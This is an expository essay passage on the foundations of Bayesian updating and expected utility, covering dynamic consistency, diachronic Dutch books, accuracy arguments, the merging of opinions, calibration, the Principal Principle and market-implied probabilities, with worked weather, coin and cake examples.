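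### Keeping to the plan

To get from plans to updating, we must assume that the agent is *dynamically consistent*, meaning that when the time comes, she still prefers what she planned to do. Suppose she plans to wear the coat after a wet forecast, but when she hears one, her weight on rain rises only to 0.6. The coat is now worth 6 to her and the umbrella 7, so she abandons the plan. To prefer the coat, she needs a weight on rain above 0.7.

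Offering her tickets on rain narrows her later weight down to 0.8. Suppose her weight on rain rises to 0.75 after a wet forecast, which is enough for the coat. We offer her a ticket that costs 0.78 and pays 1 if it rains. Before the forecast, she would plan to buy it if the forecast is wet, because this adds 0.4 × 0.22 − 0.1 × 0.78 = 0.01 to the weighted sum. At 0.75 she no longer wants it. If her later weight is anything other than 0.8, a ticket priced between that weight and 0.8 will make her depart from her plan. An agent who is dynamically consistent about all such tickets, and who still maximises expected utility with the same utilities, must therefore have conditioned on the forecast.

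In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), Hammond derived much more from a similar idea. He represents a decision as a tree, with branches for the agent's choices, for chance events with known probabilities and for events without them. He requires the agent to behave in any part of the tree as she would if that part were the whole problem. He also requires that what she is willing to end up with depend only on the consequences available, not on the shape of the tree. These conditions imply independence and something close to Savage's version of it. If her behaviour is also continuous, she maximises expected utility. Deriving subjective probabilities and Bayes' rule requires some further assumptions. The economists Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton, and later Paolo Ghirardato, proved theorems that link dynamic consistency to Bayesian updating.

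If an agent has learned only what she expected she might learn, abandoning her plan looks like a mistake by the standards she had when she made it. But her standards may be better now. If she has thought again and decided that her original weights were foolish, she has a good reason to drop a plan based on them.

An agent can carry out her whole plan without changing her beliefs. Suppose that after a wet forecast she remains 50 per cent confident of rain but starts to care four times as much about rainy days as dry ones. Multiplying belief by care gives weights in the ratio 4 to 1. After normalizing, these are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as conditioning would give, so she wears her coat and buys the ticket as planned. The updateless agent in Wei Dai's proposal also follows its original policy, without ever discarding the worlds that an observation rules out.

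In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz raises a further difficulty for arguments that use decision trees. These arguments usually place the same outcome at several points in a tree. But this may be impossible if an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about. For example, she might find getting soaked more annoying if she had turned down an umbrella that morning. The outcome would then have to include her refusal, so it couldn't occur in a tree where nobody offered her an umbrella.

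Schwarz suggests testing a decision rule on an agent who cares only about money. The correct general rule must work for her. If expected utility maximisation is the only rule that protects her from avoidable losses, it is plausibly the simplest rule that works for everyone. He admits that this last step is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. One could defend conditioning in the same way, since the ticket example requires only monetary outcomes.

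The forum post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* describes a situation much like planning. A retiring leader must choose a successor, who will then face one of several decisions. Each option in those decisions is a lottery, and the leader's own choices depend only on which lotteries are available. The leader is *reflectively stable* if, whenever some candidate would produce the same results as the leader in every decision, the leader's choice of successor also leads to those results. The post proves that the stable leaders are exactly those who maximise expected utility, with further utilities to break ties.

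For instance, take a leader who always picks the option with an expected value closest to 12. Between options worth 10 and 15, the leader picks 10. Now suppose the leader must appoint a successor, and a fair coin will determine which of two decisions the successor faces, each with those same two options. A successor who follows the leader's rule would take 10 either way, for an expected value of 10. One who would take 10 in one decision and 15 in the other would give an expected value of 12.5. That is closer to 12, so the leader appoints the second successor, even though that successor would sometimes choose differently from the leader.

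If we think of the successor as the agent's later self, this is an argument for keeping to one's plans. The post suggests that choosing a thought and acting on it after a new observation may have the same structure. But the leader knows the chances of the decisions and of every outcome, so the theorem doesn't supply weights on worlds, and the successor has no beliefs to revise. The result therefore supports the claim that a stable agent wants its later choices to match its present ones, but it doesn't show that the agent must update by Bayes' rule.

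### What the agent expects to gain from conditioning

In 1976 Peter M. Brown argued for conditioning by asking which updating rule an agent should want to have. She knows that she will hear a forecast, change her beliefs by some rule and then choose whatever has the highest expected utility by her new beliefs. In the weather example, her present beliefs assign these values to different rules:

| Confidence in rain after a wet and a fine forecast | What she will wear | Value by her present beliefs |
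|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (conditioning) | Coat, shirt | 8 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | Coat, shirt | 8 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Umbrella, umbrella | 7 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Umbrella, umbrella | 7 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | Shirt, coat | 2 |

The overconfident rule does as well as conditioning here, but not with every set of options. After a wet forecast, it would lead her to pay 0.9 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, though by her present beliefs the ticket would then be worth only 0.8. No rule has a higher expected utility than conditioning, whatever the options. The proof reverses the earlier derivation, and *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets it out in full. After each forecast, no option has a higher conditional expected utility than the one a conditioner picks. A rule's overall expected utility is the sum of these conditional expected utilities, each multiplied by the probability of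 its forecast, so no other rule can have a higher total.

In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) replaced the value of her clothes with the accuracy of her beliefs, and proved that, under certain conditions, conditioning is the only updating rule that maximises expected epistemic utility. The forecaster's penalty can serve as an example. It was (1 − *r*)² if the event happened and *r*² if it didn't, where *r* is her confidence in the event. Conditioning takes her to 0.8 after a wet forecast, and by her present beliefs the expected penalty in that case is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Moving only to 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.20, and staying at 0.5 has one of 0.25.

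Their theorem depends on how we measure accuracy. If the penalty were the distance from the truth, 1 − *r* in the rain and *r* in dry weather, the expected penalty after a wet forecast would be 0.8 − 0.6*r*. This is lowest when *r* is 1, so she should plan to become certain of rain. The theorem excludes such measures by requiring that anyone with probabilistic beliefs expects her own beliefs to be more accurate than any others. James Joyce defended this requirement by imagining that a person learns the objective chances. If she learns that the chance of rain is 0.8, her degree of belief should be 0.8, and a measure of accuracy shouldn't give her a reason to change it. Alan Hájek has objected to this defence.

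Both arguments evaluate a rule by the beliefs the agent has before the forecast. They give her a good reason to plan to condition, or to take a pill that would make her do it. They give less reason to condition to someone who has already heard a wet forecast and now assigns rain a probability of 0.6. Taking the umbrella is the right choice by her new beliefs, and she expects 0.6 to be more accurate than any other number.

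One response is to assess her beliefs after the evidence arrives. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) returns to an argument of this kind, which its author had made with Hannes Leitgeb and later gave up. After a wet forecast, we compare degrees of belief only in the worlds that remain, using the original weights. The quantity to minimise is 0.4(1 − *r*)² + 0.1*r*², which is lowest at 0.8. This argument applies to her at the right moment, but it assumes that she should keep using her old weights for the remaining worlds. A person who has moved to 0.6 will ask why she should, since accepting that assumption already means accepting most of what conditioning requires.

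In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, Briggs and Pettigrew look for an improvement that doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. We can score a set of beliefs by adding up the squared differences from the truth, which is 1 for the actual world and 0 for the other three. Her total penalty is the sum of her scores before and after the forecast. If she starts with the usual weights but moves only to 0.6 after a wet forecast and 0.4 after a fine one, that total is 0.86 if the forecast is right and 1.86 if it is wrong.

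She could instead have started with a third on each world where the forecast is right and a sixth on each of the others, and then conditioned. Her confidence in rain would have become two thirds after a wet forecast and one third after a fine one. Her total penalty would have been about 0.83 where the forecast is right and 1.83 where it is wrong, which is better in every world. But this improvement involves changing her starting beliefs too, and the totals give accuracy before the forecast the same weight as accuracy afterwards. If she cares only about being accurate from now on, the comparison gives her no reason to move from 0.6 to 0.8.

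### A bookmaker who waits for the forecast

The best-known argument for updating by conditioning uses bets at two times. According to *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018), David Lewis proved the underlying theorem in a handout for a Princeton seminar in 1972. Paul Teller published it the following year, crediting Lewis, who published his own version much later.

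Suppose the agent's rule is to become 60 per cent confident of rain after a wet forecast, although her original beliefs imply 80 per cent. Before the forecast, a bookmaker who knows this sells her a ticket for 0.8 that pays 1 if it rains, and he promises a refund if the forecast is fine. She considers this a fair price. He also offers her a side bet in which she wins 0.1 if the forecast is wet and loses 0.1 if it is fine, which she considers fair because she thinks the two forecasts equally likely. If the forecast is wet, he then offers to buy the ticket back for 0.6, which is by then her own valuation.

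| | Wet forecast, rain | Wet forecast, dry | Fine forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the ticket for 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Selling it for 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Side bet | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

She loses 0.1 whatever happens. If her rule made her 90 per cent confident instead, the bookmaker could make a similar profit by reversing the bets. Pettigrew states both halves of the theorem. The second half is that an agent who conditions will never, across a pair of decisions, make choices that another available pair of choices would have beaten in this way.

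Taken together, the agent's bets are an inefficient policy, because she could have refused them all and lost nothing. So the argument connects updating with Pareto efficiency, but only if she judges each bet separately, by her beliefs at the time. If she chose one efficient policy at the outset and followed it, she would never make this series of bets, even if her confidence after a wet forecast were 0.6.

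She could also avoid the guaranteed loss by foreseeing that she will sell the ticket for 0.6 and refusing to pay 0.8 for it now. Defenders of the argument can answer that something is wrong with a person who must turn down bets she considers fair because she doesn't trust her own future opinions. Brown's argument supports them, since the agent still expects, by her present beliefs, to dress worse than if she conditioned.

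The bookmaker also needs to know her rule in advance. If she has no rule, and finds one morning that her probability is 0.6, he could not have known whether to sell her the ticket or buy one from her. The argument is therefore about rules for changing one's mind, and doesn't show that a particular unplanned change is irrational.

Critics also compare a person at two times with a married couple. If a wife is 80 per cent confident of rain and her husband 60 per cent, a bookmaker can sell her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains for 0.8, and buy the same ticket from him for 0.6. The couple is sure to lose 0.2, but neither need be irrational. The agent's loss reveals a fault in her beliefs only if a person should agree with her earlier self in a way that spouses need not agree with each other. The bets don't prove this assumption, though it may well be true when nothing has happened except the forecast.

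#### The same bets against self-doubt

The argument may also prove too much. Bas van Fraassen used a similar series of bets to defend a principle he called Reflection. It requires that, on the supposition that you will later have confidence *r* in rain, your confidence in rain now be *r*. This is implausible, because if you know that a persuasive guest at tonight's party convinces everybody that it will rain, learning that you will leave 90 per cent confident should not make you 90 per cent confident now.

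Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that the bets against Reflection don't guarantee a loss. Suppose you think there is an even chance that the guest will bring your confidence in rain to 0.9, and your confidence in rain on the supposition that this happens is still 0.5. Van Fraassen's bookmaker buys a ticket on rain from you for 0.5, and the sale is cancelled unless you reach 0.9. If you do, he sells the ticket back to you for 0.9, and you lose 0.4. He adds a side bet that wins you 0.2 if you reach 0.9 and loses you 0.2 if you don't, so you lose 0.2 overall in both cases.

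But the bookmaker must be able to tell what you believe after the party. If you have reached 0.9 and he doesn't notice, he won't sell the ticket back. If the day then stays dry, you keep the 0.5 and the 0.2 from the side bet. Rescorla sees no reason to leave such mistakes out of the calculation, and he argues that people also make them about their own beliefs. In the forecast example, by contrast, the bookmaker only has to hear the forecast. Rescorla proves that an agent with any rule other than conditioning can face a sure loss even if nobody has infallible access to her beliefs.

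This answers the charge that the two arguments must either both succeed or both fail. Rescorla leaves open whether the argument for conditioning succeeds. Rachael Briggs had earlier proposed a test to separate bets that reveal incoherent beliefs from bets that reveal only self-doubt. Mahtani replies in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that the test is too strict about coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

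#### Evidence with more than one permitted response

The standard betting argument also assumes that an updating rule allows only one response to each piece of evidence. Pettigrew thinks this assumption needs a defence, because Bayesians are very permissive about a person's starting beliefs. In his example, a meteorologist gives a 60 per cent probability that a hurricane has come ashore at Panama City, 20 at Pensacola, 15 at Mobile and 5 at Biloxi. A friend then tells her that it hit Florida, which leaves Panama City and Pensacola. Conditioning gives these 75 and 25 per cent. Another rule would let her adopt either 70 and 30 or 80 and 20.

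If she is equally likely to adopt either response, the two average to 75 and 25, and we can describe her as conditioning on both the friend's answer and how she responded to it. Pettigrew examines the betting argument, the expected utility argument and the two arguments about accuracy. He finds that one of the four needs the assumption of a single response. The other three can be reformulated in two ways, and only one of those ways lets them work without the assumption.

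All four arguments also assume that the agent learns for certain which of several possibilities is true, where the possibilities exclude each other and cover every case. This holds when she reads a digital scale, but may not when she hears a forecast through a wall. If she is 90 per cent sure that the forecast was wet, her confidence in rain would naturally be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent, but she hasn't ruled out any of the four worlds. The Pareto derivation avoids this problem by treating the muffled sound as the observation, though she would then need weights on worlds that differ in what she hears.

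### Weights that shift between people

The weights given to different people can also follow the formula for conditioning. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and later work by Critch and Russell study a machine that serves several people with different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. A whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it, half a cake 20, and no cake 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

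The robot could split the cake between Alice and Bob whatever its colour, which is worth 20 to each. It could also give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from that policy, and so does Bob. The policy is in effect a bet between them about the colour, and both prefer it to sharing.

No fixed weights on Alice and Bob can produce this policy. If the robot gives Alice's utility a weight between one third and two thirds, it always splits the cake. With more weight on her it always gives her the whole cake, and with less it always gives the cake to Bob. In the borderline cases it could let the colour decide between two equally good options, but then either Alice or Bob would expect at most 20.

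The robot must instead multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot observes. If both weights start at 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which scale to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob. Over a longer series of observations, the robot gives increasing priority to whoever has predicted them better.

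This is the calculation in Bayes' theorem, and the proof shows why. The best policy for Alice and Bob is also the best policy for an agent who thinks a coin toss decided whether the world works as Alice believes or as Bob believes. The starting weights are the coin's probabilities, and the agent uses the cake to infer how the coin probably landed. But Critch warns that the shift in weights means something different from Bayesian updating. If Alice had paid for most of the robot and bargained for a starting weight of 0.75, that number would reflect her share of the cost, and the robot would not need any beliefs about the cake.

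Keeping to the plan matters here too. Once Bob sees a red cake, he would much rather split it than honour the bet, so Critch and Russell say that such agreements could help negotiations if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. If the robot went back to equal weights after seeing the red cake, it would split the cake, and a policy of splitting would have been worth only 20 to each party at the start.

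## Whether the weights match frequencies

The robot's policy would be efficient even if Alice and Bob both predicted the cakes' colours badly, because efficiency doesn't require anyone's beliefs to be accurate.

A statistician sees 100 tosses of a coin and must then estimate its chance of heads. Each possible value of that chance is a world, and her penalty is the squared difference between her estimate and the true chance. The obvious estimate is the share of heads she has seen. If the true chance is *p*, the expected penalty for this estimate is *p*(1 − *p*)/100. A colleague ignores the tosses and always estimates 0.3.

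| True chance of heads | Penalty for always saying 0.3 | Expected penalty for the share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.0021 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.0024 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.0009 |

The colleague does better only if the true chance is between about 0.26 and 0.35. Yet his rule is efficient. Suppose another rule does at least as well as his whatever the true chance. If the chance is 0.3, his penalty is zero, so the other rule's expected penalty must be zero too. Since a squared distance is never negative, the other rule must give 0.3 after every sequence of tosses that could occur. Every sequence could occur when the chance is 0.3, so the other rule always gives 0.3 and is the same as his.

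The only weights that support his rule put everything on a chance of 0.3. If he gave any weight to other chances, his best estimate would be higher after 100 heads than after 100 tails. Weights can also fail to match frequencies without being dogmatic like his. For example, a weight of one half on rain fits the man with the umbrella, though it rains one day in ten where he lives.

### Treating the order of trials as irrelevant

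De Finetti found an assumption that connects belief with frequency. An agent's beliefs about a series of tosses are *exchangeable* if the probability she gives a sequence depends only on how many heads it contains. For example, she considers heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads equally probable.

De Finetti's theorem says that if her beliefs about an endless series are exchangeable, there is exactly one way to spread weight over the possible chances of heads, from 0 to 1, that reproduces all her probabilities. If μ is this spread of weight, then a particular sequence with *k* heads in *n* tosses has the probability

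P = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

Here θ is a possible chance of heads, and the integral averages over all such chances. The agent bets as if the coin had a fixed but unknown chance of heads, even if she doesn't believe that coins have objective chances, and μ is also her opinion about the long-run frequency of heads.

The spreads that statisticians call Beta distributions make the arithmetic easy. An agent who starts with Beta(*a*, *b*) and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses gives the next toss a probability of heads of

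(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

So *a* and *b* work like imaginary heads and tails that she counts along with the real ones. Beta(1, 1) spreads the weight evenly over all chances, while larger numbers concentrate it. If half the tosses land heads, four agents with exchangeable beliefs will make these forecasts:

| Starting weights | Before any tosses | After 100 tosses | After 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
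| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Beta(30, 70) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Beta(3000, 7000) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Everything on 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The third agent can be persuaded, but only by a lot of evidence, and after 100 tosses she is hard to distinguish from the fourth.

The Pareto theorem does not require an agent to have exchangeable beliefs. A gambler who thinks a coin is due for tails after a run of heads can still obey the laws of probability and update by conditioning. Exchangeability can also be a mistake. If it rains every other day, someone who treats the order of days as irrelevant will miss the pattern and eventually forecast about a 50% chance of rain each day.

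### When beliefs converge on the truth

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, reviews what an agent needs in order to learn the true chance. The statistician David Freedman proved that when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die, the agent's weights will almost surely concentrate around the true chance if and only if she starts with positive weight on every region around it, however small. The exact value can have zero weight. For a true chance of 0.5, Beta(1, 1) meets the condition because it gives positive weight to every interval around 0.5, though none to 0.5 itself. "Almost surely" is needed because a fair coin could land heads a third of the time forever, though the chance of this is zero.

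Dogmatic weights break the condition, and the agent may then never settle on any answer, even a wrong one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers an agent who tosses a fair coin but gives equal weight to two opposite biases and none to the coin being fair. Suppose the two biases are 0.7 and 0.3 towards heads. Each head multiplies the ratio of their weights by 7/3, and each tail divides it by 7/3. When heads are five ahead, she is almost 99 per cent confident that the bias is 0.7, and when tails are five ahead, she is equally confident that it is 0.3. Because the coin is fair, the lead almost surely keeps switching between heads and tails for ever, so she keeps moving from one false belief to the other.

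If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, spreading the weights widely may not be enough to lead the agent to the truth. Freedman showed that an agent can give positive weight to every region around the truth and still become more and more confident of a particular falsehood. Some starting weights lead to the truth in these problems, whatever the truth is, but the agent has to choose them carefully.

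### When opinions merge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins asked in 1962 when two people who see the same evidence will come to agree. Let P and Q be their probabilities, and suppose that Q gives zero to everything to which P gives zero. By Q's own probabilities, it is then certain that

the largest value of |P(A | data) − Q(A | data)|, for any event A,

shrinks to zero as the data accumulate. If each gives zero to exactly the same things as the other, both are certain that they will come to agree.

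QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the proof, which tracks the ratio of the probabilities that the two people assigned to the data so far. Under Q, this ratio converges to a positive number with probability 1. If their forecasts continued to differ, new data would keep changing the ratio, so once it has settled, their forecasts must be almost the same.

QuantEcon also simulates a sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior, whose initial forecasts of heads are 0.11 and 0.89. After 600 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is 0.65, their forecasts are about 0.635 and 0.647, but their probabilities still differ by 0.23 on some event concerning the long-run frequency. Agreement about the next toss, which economists call weak merging, can come long before agreement about the whole future. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't cover this coin, because both people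 give zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. A different theorem guarantees that they eventually agree.

In *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) study individual sequences instead of probabilities. For forecasters whose probabilities a computer could calculate, they use a form of weak merging to characterise the sequences that count as random by standard algorithmic tests.

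Dogmatic weights prevent merging as well as convergence. If one person puts all their weight on a chance of 0.3 and another puts all theirs on 0.7, each is certain of a long-run frequency that the other has ruled out, and their forecasts stay 0.4 apart forever.

Agreement doesn't guarantee truth either, since the sceptic and the optimist would both miss a pattern of rain on alternate days. The theorem guarantees that an agent will reach the truth only if the agent gives positive probability to everything that has a positive chance of happening. Hilary Putnam proved that no computable set of starting weights can give positive probability to every possibility. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), each one gives zero probability to some computable hypothesis. The paper concludes that people can expect to converge only if they already share substantive assumptions about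 the world.

### Forecasters who are certain of their own accuracy

A weather forecaster is *well calibrated* if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which he says 30 per cent, and similarly for his other forecasts. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster, one who obeys the laws of probability and updates by conditioning on each day's weather, must be certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run.

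In the theorem, a critic picks the days on which to test the forecaster. The critic can use any method, such as choosing days after rain or days with a forecast near 30 per cent, but must decide about each day before its weather is known. If the test goes on for ever, the forecaster gives probability one to the claim that the difference between the share of test days with rain and his average forecast for them tends to zero.

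The proof uses the fact that he never expects to be wrong in a particular direction. His error on a given day is 1 if it rains or 0 if it is dry, minus his forecast. Whatever has happened so far, his expected error for tomorrow is zero, or he would have given a different forecast. His errors are therefore uncorrelated under his own probabilities. Each has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average error over *n* days has a variance of at most 1/(4*n*). For 10,000 days, that is a standard deviation of at most 0.005. Dawid obtains the result about endless tests from the mathematics of fair games.

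Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, point out that a coherent forecaster may not expect to be calibrated unless she finds out each day what the weather was. Suppose that on 31 December someone with a Beta(1, 1) prior has to forecast rain for every day of the next year. She says 50 per cent for each day, but she thinks the share of rainy days is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

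Good calibration is also compatible with poor forecasting. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives the example of rain on alternate days. A forecaster who always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain is calibrated overall, and so is one who always says 0 or 100 per cent and is always right. Testing only the days after rain exposes the first forecaster, because none of those days is wet.

#### Dawid's doubts

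Dawid found his own theorem troubling. Forecasters are often badly calibrated, and he thought no realistic forecaster would be too sure of himself. Suppose it has rained on only 20 per cent of the days for which a forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance of rain. The sensible response is to say 20 per cent in future when he would have said 30. But his probabilities already took his record into account, so if he adjusts the number, he departs from them and is no longer coherent. Dawid concluded that a forecaster should treat his own probabilities as tentatively as he would a computer program, and replace them if they do badly.

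In a published comment, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence was never meant to guarantee success. A person who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and sure of dry weather on every even-numbered day is coherent, but Kadane would expect her to be wrong before many days had passed. He also thought that nobody could have the probabilities in the theorem, because they would have to cover every future observation and every new meteorological theory. A real forecaster who changes his mind may be responding to something he had failed to consider.

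#### Belot's objection

If it snows whenever a forecaster gives snow a probability below one half and stays dry otherwise, his probabilities are far too low on the snowy days and too high on the dry ones. Oakes (1985) proved that no forecaster can be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, goes further and argues that every forecaster fails to be calibrated on typical sequences.

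"Typical" has a technical meaning here, defined by a game in which two players take turns adding finitely many days to a sequence. A property is typical if the second player can always make sure that the finished sequence has it. On each turn, the second player can add days whose outcomes go against the forecasts until the forecaster's average error is at least a quarter in one direction or the other. The forecaster therefore never becomes calibrated, whatever the first player does. Yet if he is a Bayesian, he gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which he fails. Belot objects that a theory of rationality shouldn't require people to be certain of success at a task where failure is typical.

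His sense of "typical" is open to challenge. On every turn, the second player could also add heads until 90 per cent of all tosses are heads, then tails until 90 per cent are tails. So by the same standard, a typical sequence of tosses has no long-run frequency of heads. Someone who expects a coin to have a long-run frequency of heads has already rejected this standard, and may reasonably reject it for the weather too.

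But even if failure isn't typical, a modest person might want to give it some probability. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think critics have attacked too strong a version of Belot's argument. Belot's complaint in *Bayesian Orgulity* is that Bayesianism requires certainty, so showing that certainty is sometimes reasonable doesn't answer it.

A Bayesian can doubt that she will converge to the truth if she gives up *countable additivity*, which extends the additivity law to infinite lists of propositions. De Finetti denied that rationality requires it. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) describes a severe failure to converge, in which agents' confidence in a false hypothesis approaches certainty and they cannot tell this apart from learning the truth. The exact connection between countable additivity and convergence is still under study, and *Almost-Uniform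 Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) rules out one way of characterizing it.

This escape is also less complete for calibration, because it applies only to an infinite future. The calculation with 1/(4*n*) uses only finitely many days and ordinary additivity. It shows that a coherent forecaster must be at least 99 per cent confident that his average error over the next 10,000 days (about 27 years) will be within 0.05.

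Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument against agents with precise probabilities. He thinks the argument doesn't carry over neatly to agents whose beliefs are represented by ranges of probabilities, and counts this in favour of imprecise beliefs.

Dawid and Belot reasonably want modesty, but the more basic point about the weights is that the forecaster's certainty is only his own opinion. The stubborn colleague is certain that 30 per cent of tosses will land heads. If the coin is fair, he is wrong, and his certainty comes from the same mistaken weights.

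### Beliefs about known chances

Lewis proposed a rule in 1980 that directly connects belief with chance. His *Principal Principle* says that, on the supposition that an event has a chance of *x*, one's degree of belief in it should be *x*:

C(A | the chance of A is *x*, and E) = *x*

Here C is the person's initial degree of belief and E is any further evidence that bears on A only through A's chance. If she has already seen the coin land heads, that evidence is not of this kind, and her degree of belief needn't stay at one half.

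She can use the principle and her beliefs about the chances to work out what frequencies to expect. If she knows that a coin has a 0.3 chance of heads on each toss, whatever the results of the other tosses, she should be about 95 per cent confident that the share of heads in 1,000 tosses will be between 0.27 and 0.33.

The principle that confidence should match known chances is separate from the laws of probability. Someone who is certain that the chance of heads is 0.3 but is 60 per cent confident of heads violates it, although her beliefs can obey all those laws. If she pays 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, her choice is efficient when the worlds are heads and tails, because refusing would leave her worse off if the coin landed heads. The statistical version of the Pareto theorem avoids such cases by averaging her utility in each world using that world's chances, which in effect assumes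 that she accepts those chances.

The principle does not exclude the stubborn colleague either. He is certain that the chance of heads is 0.3, and he is 30 per cent confident of heads, as the principle requires. He is wrong to be certain, but to criticise him for that we need a further norm, such as one against ruling out live possibilities before seeing any evidence.

### Probabilities read off market prices

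Wentworth compares inferring weights from an agent's choices to inferring probabilities from the prices of stock options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a stated price on a certain date. If the stated price is 99, the option is worth 1 if the share trades at 100 on that date, 2 if it trades at 101, and nothing if it trades at 99 or below.

Suppose the share will end at a whole number of dollars. A trader buys one call option with a strike price of $99 and one at $101, and sells two at $100. If the share ends at $100, the combination pays $1. If it ends at $101, the first option pays her $2 and she owes $2 on the two she sold, so the combination pays nothing. It also pays nothing at every other price. Dividing the combination's cost by today's price for a guaranteed dollar gives the market-implied probability that the share will end at $100.

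The probabilities implied by asset prices are non-negative and sum to one if the prices allow no riskless profit, but they need not match frequencies. Suppose recessions happen in half of all years, and everyone knows it. A dollar gives people one unit of utility in a good year and two in a recession, when many are short of money. A ticket that pays a dollar in a recession is then worth ½ × 2 = 1 unit, and a ticket that pays a dollar in a good year is worth ½ × 1 = ½. The first ticket therefore costs twice as much as the second, so the prices imply a 2/3 probability of recession.

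Someone who knows the true frequency of recessions can make money on average by selling recession tickets, but she gains no expected utility. If a guaranteed dollar costs a dollar, she sells each ticket for about 67 cents and pays out 50 cents on average. But she pays out in recessions, when a dollar is worth 2 units of utility to her, compared with 1.5 on average. The sale therefore adds 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 unit of expected utility, and the payout subtracts ½ × 2 = 1. The ticket price of 2/3 combines the likelihood of a recession with the value of a dollar in one, as the weights of a person with state-dependent utility do.

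### Whether markets drive out inaccurate traders

Another participant in the same discussion suggested that option prices might still carry good information because traders who price options well earn more, and those who now hold most of the money have been through many rounds of selection for higher returns. According to QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman also conjectured in the 1950s that markets move wealth to traders with more realistic beliefs. If they were right, selection might make prices accurate even though market efficiency doesn't guarantee it.

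For example, suppose traders buy tickets each day on the toss of a fair coin. Anna thinks the chance of heads is 0.5 and Carl thinks it is 0.3. Each splits their money between heads and tails tickets in proportion to these probabilities, which is the best plan for someone who values every doubling of their money equally. Heads multiplies the ratio of Anna's wealth to Carl's by 0.5/0.3, and tails multiplies it by 0.5/0.7. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the ratio has grown about 6,000-fold. The robot used the same calculation to shift its weights between Alice and Bob.

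Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that if an allocation is Pareto-efficient across traders, whether a trader survives in the long run or loses almost everything depends only on her beliefs and her *discount factor*. The discount factor measures how much she values the future compared with the present. Complete markets, where people can buy a ticket on every possible outcome, lead to such allocations.

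All else being equal, such markets favour Bayesians who haven't ruled out the truth. Blume and Easley add that, among these Bayesians, the markets favour those with less to learn. Suppose Dora starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, Anna's wealth has grown about 8 times as much as Dora's, and after 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, about 80 times as much. Dora's forecasts become as good as Anna's, but she never recovers what she lost while learning, and her share of the wealth shrinks towards zero.

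The result depends on several conditions:

- **Equal patience.** If Anna spends 12 per cent of her wealth each day and Carl spends 2 per cent, her better forecasts no longer make up for her spending. The ratio of her wealth to his falls by about 2 per cent a day on average, and Carl eventually owns nearly everything.
- **An accurate competitor.** If the only traders think the chance is 0.3 and 0.2, the first takes over the market and the price of heads settles near 0.3. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* adds that selection can even destroy information, because traders with opposite errors might have balanced each other out.
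- **Complete markets.** If people can't buy tickets on every outcome, Blume and Easley find that survival can also depend on their utilities, and accurate traders may not win. For instance, if people can only save at a fixed rate, someone who wrongly expects hard times may save more and end up richer.

Blume and Easley later showed that a trader can disappear despite meeting the conditions that they and others had found necessary for survival.

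Selection can therefore make beliefs more accurate, but only where people who make mistakes are driven out of the market. The man who carries his umbrella on dry days is less comfortable, but nobody replaces him. Even a market that has removed every inaccurate trader doesn't produce prices that match frequencies. The remaining traders may all know that recessions come in half of all years, but they will still pay twice as much for a dollar in a recession as for a dollar in any other year, so the probability of a recession implied by prices will still be 2/3.
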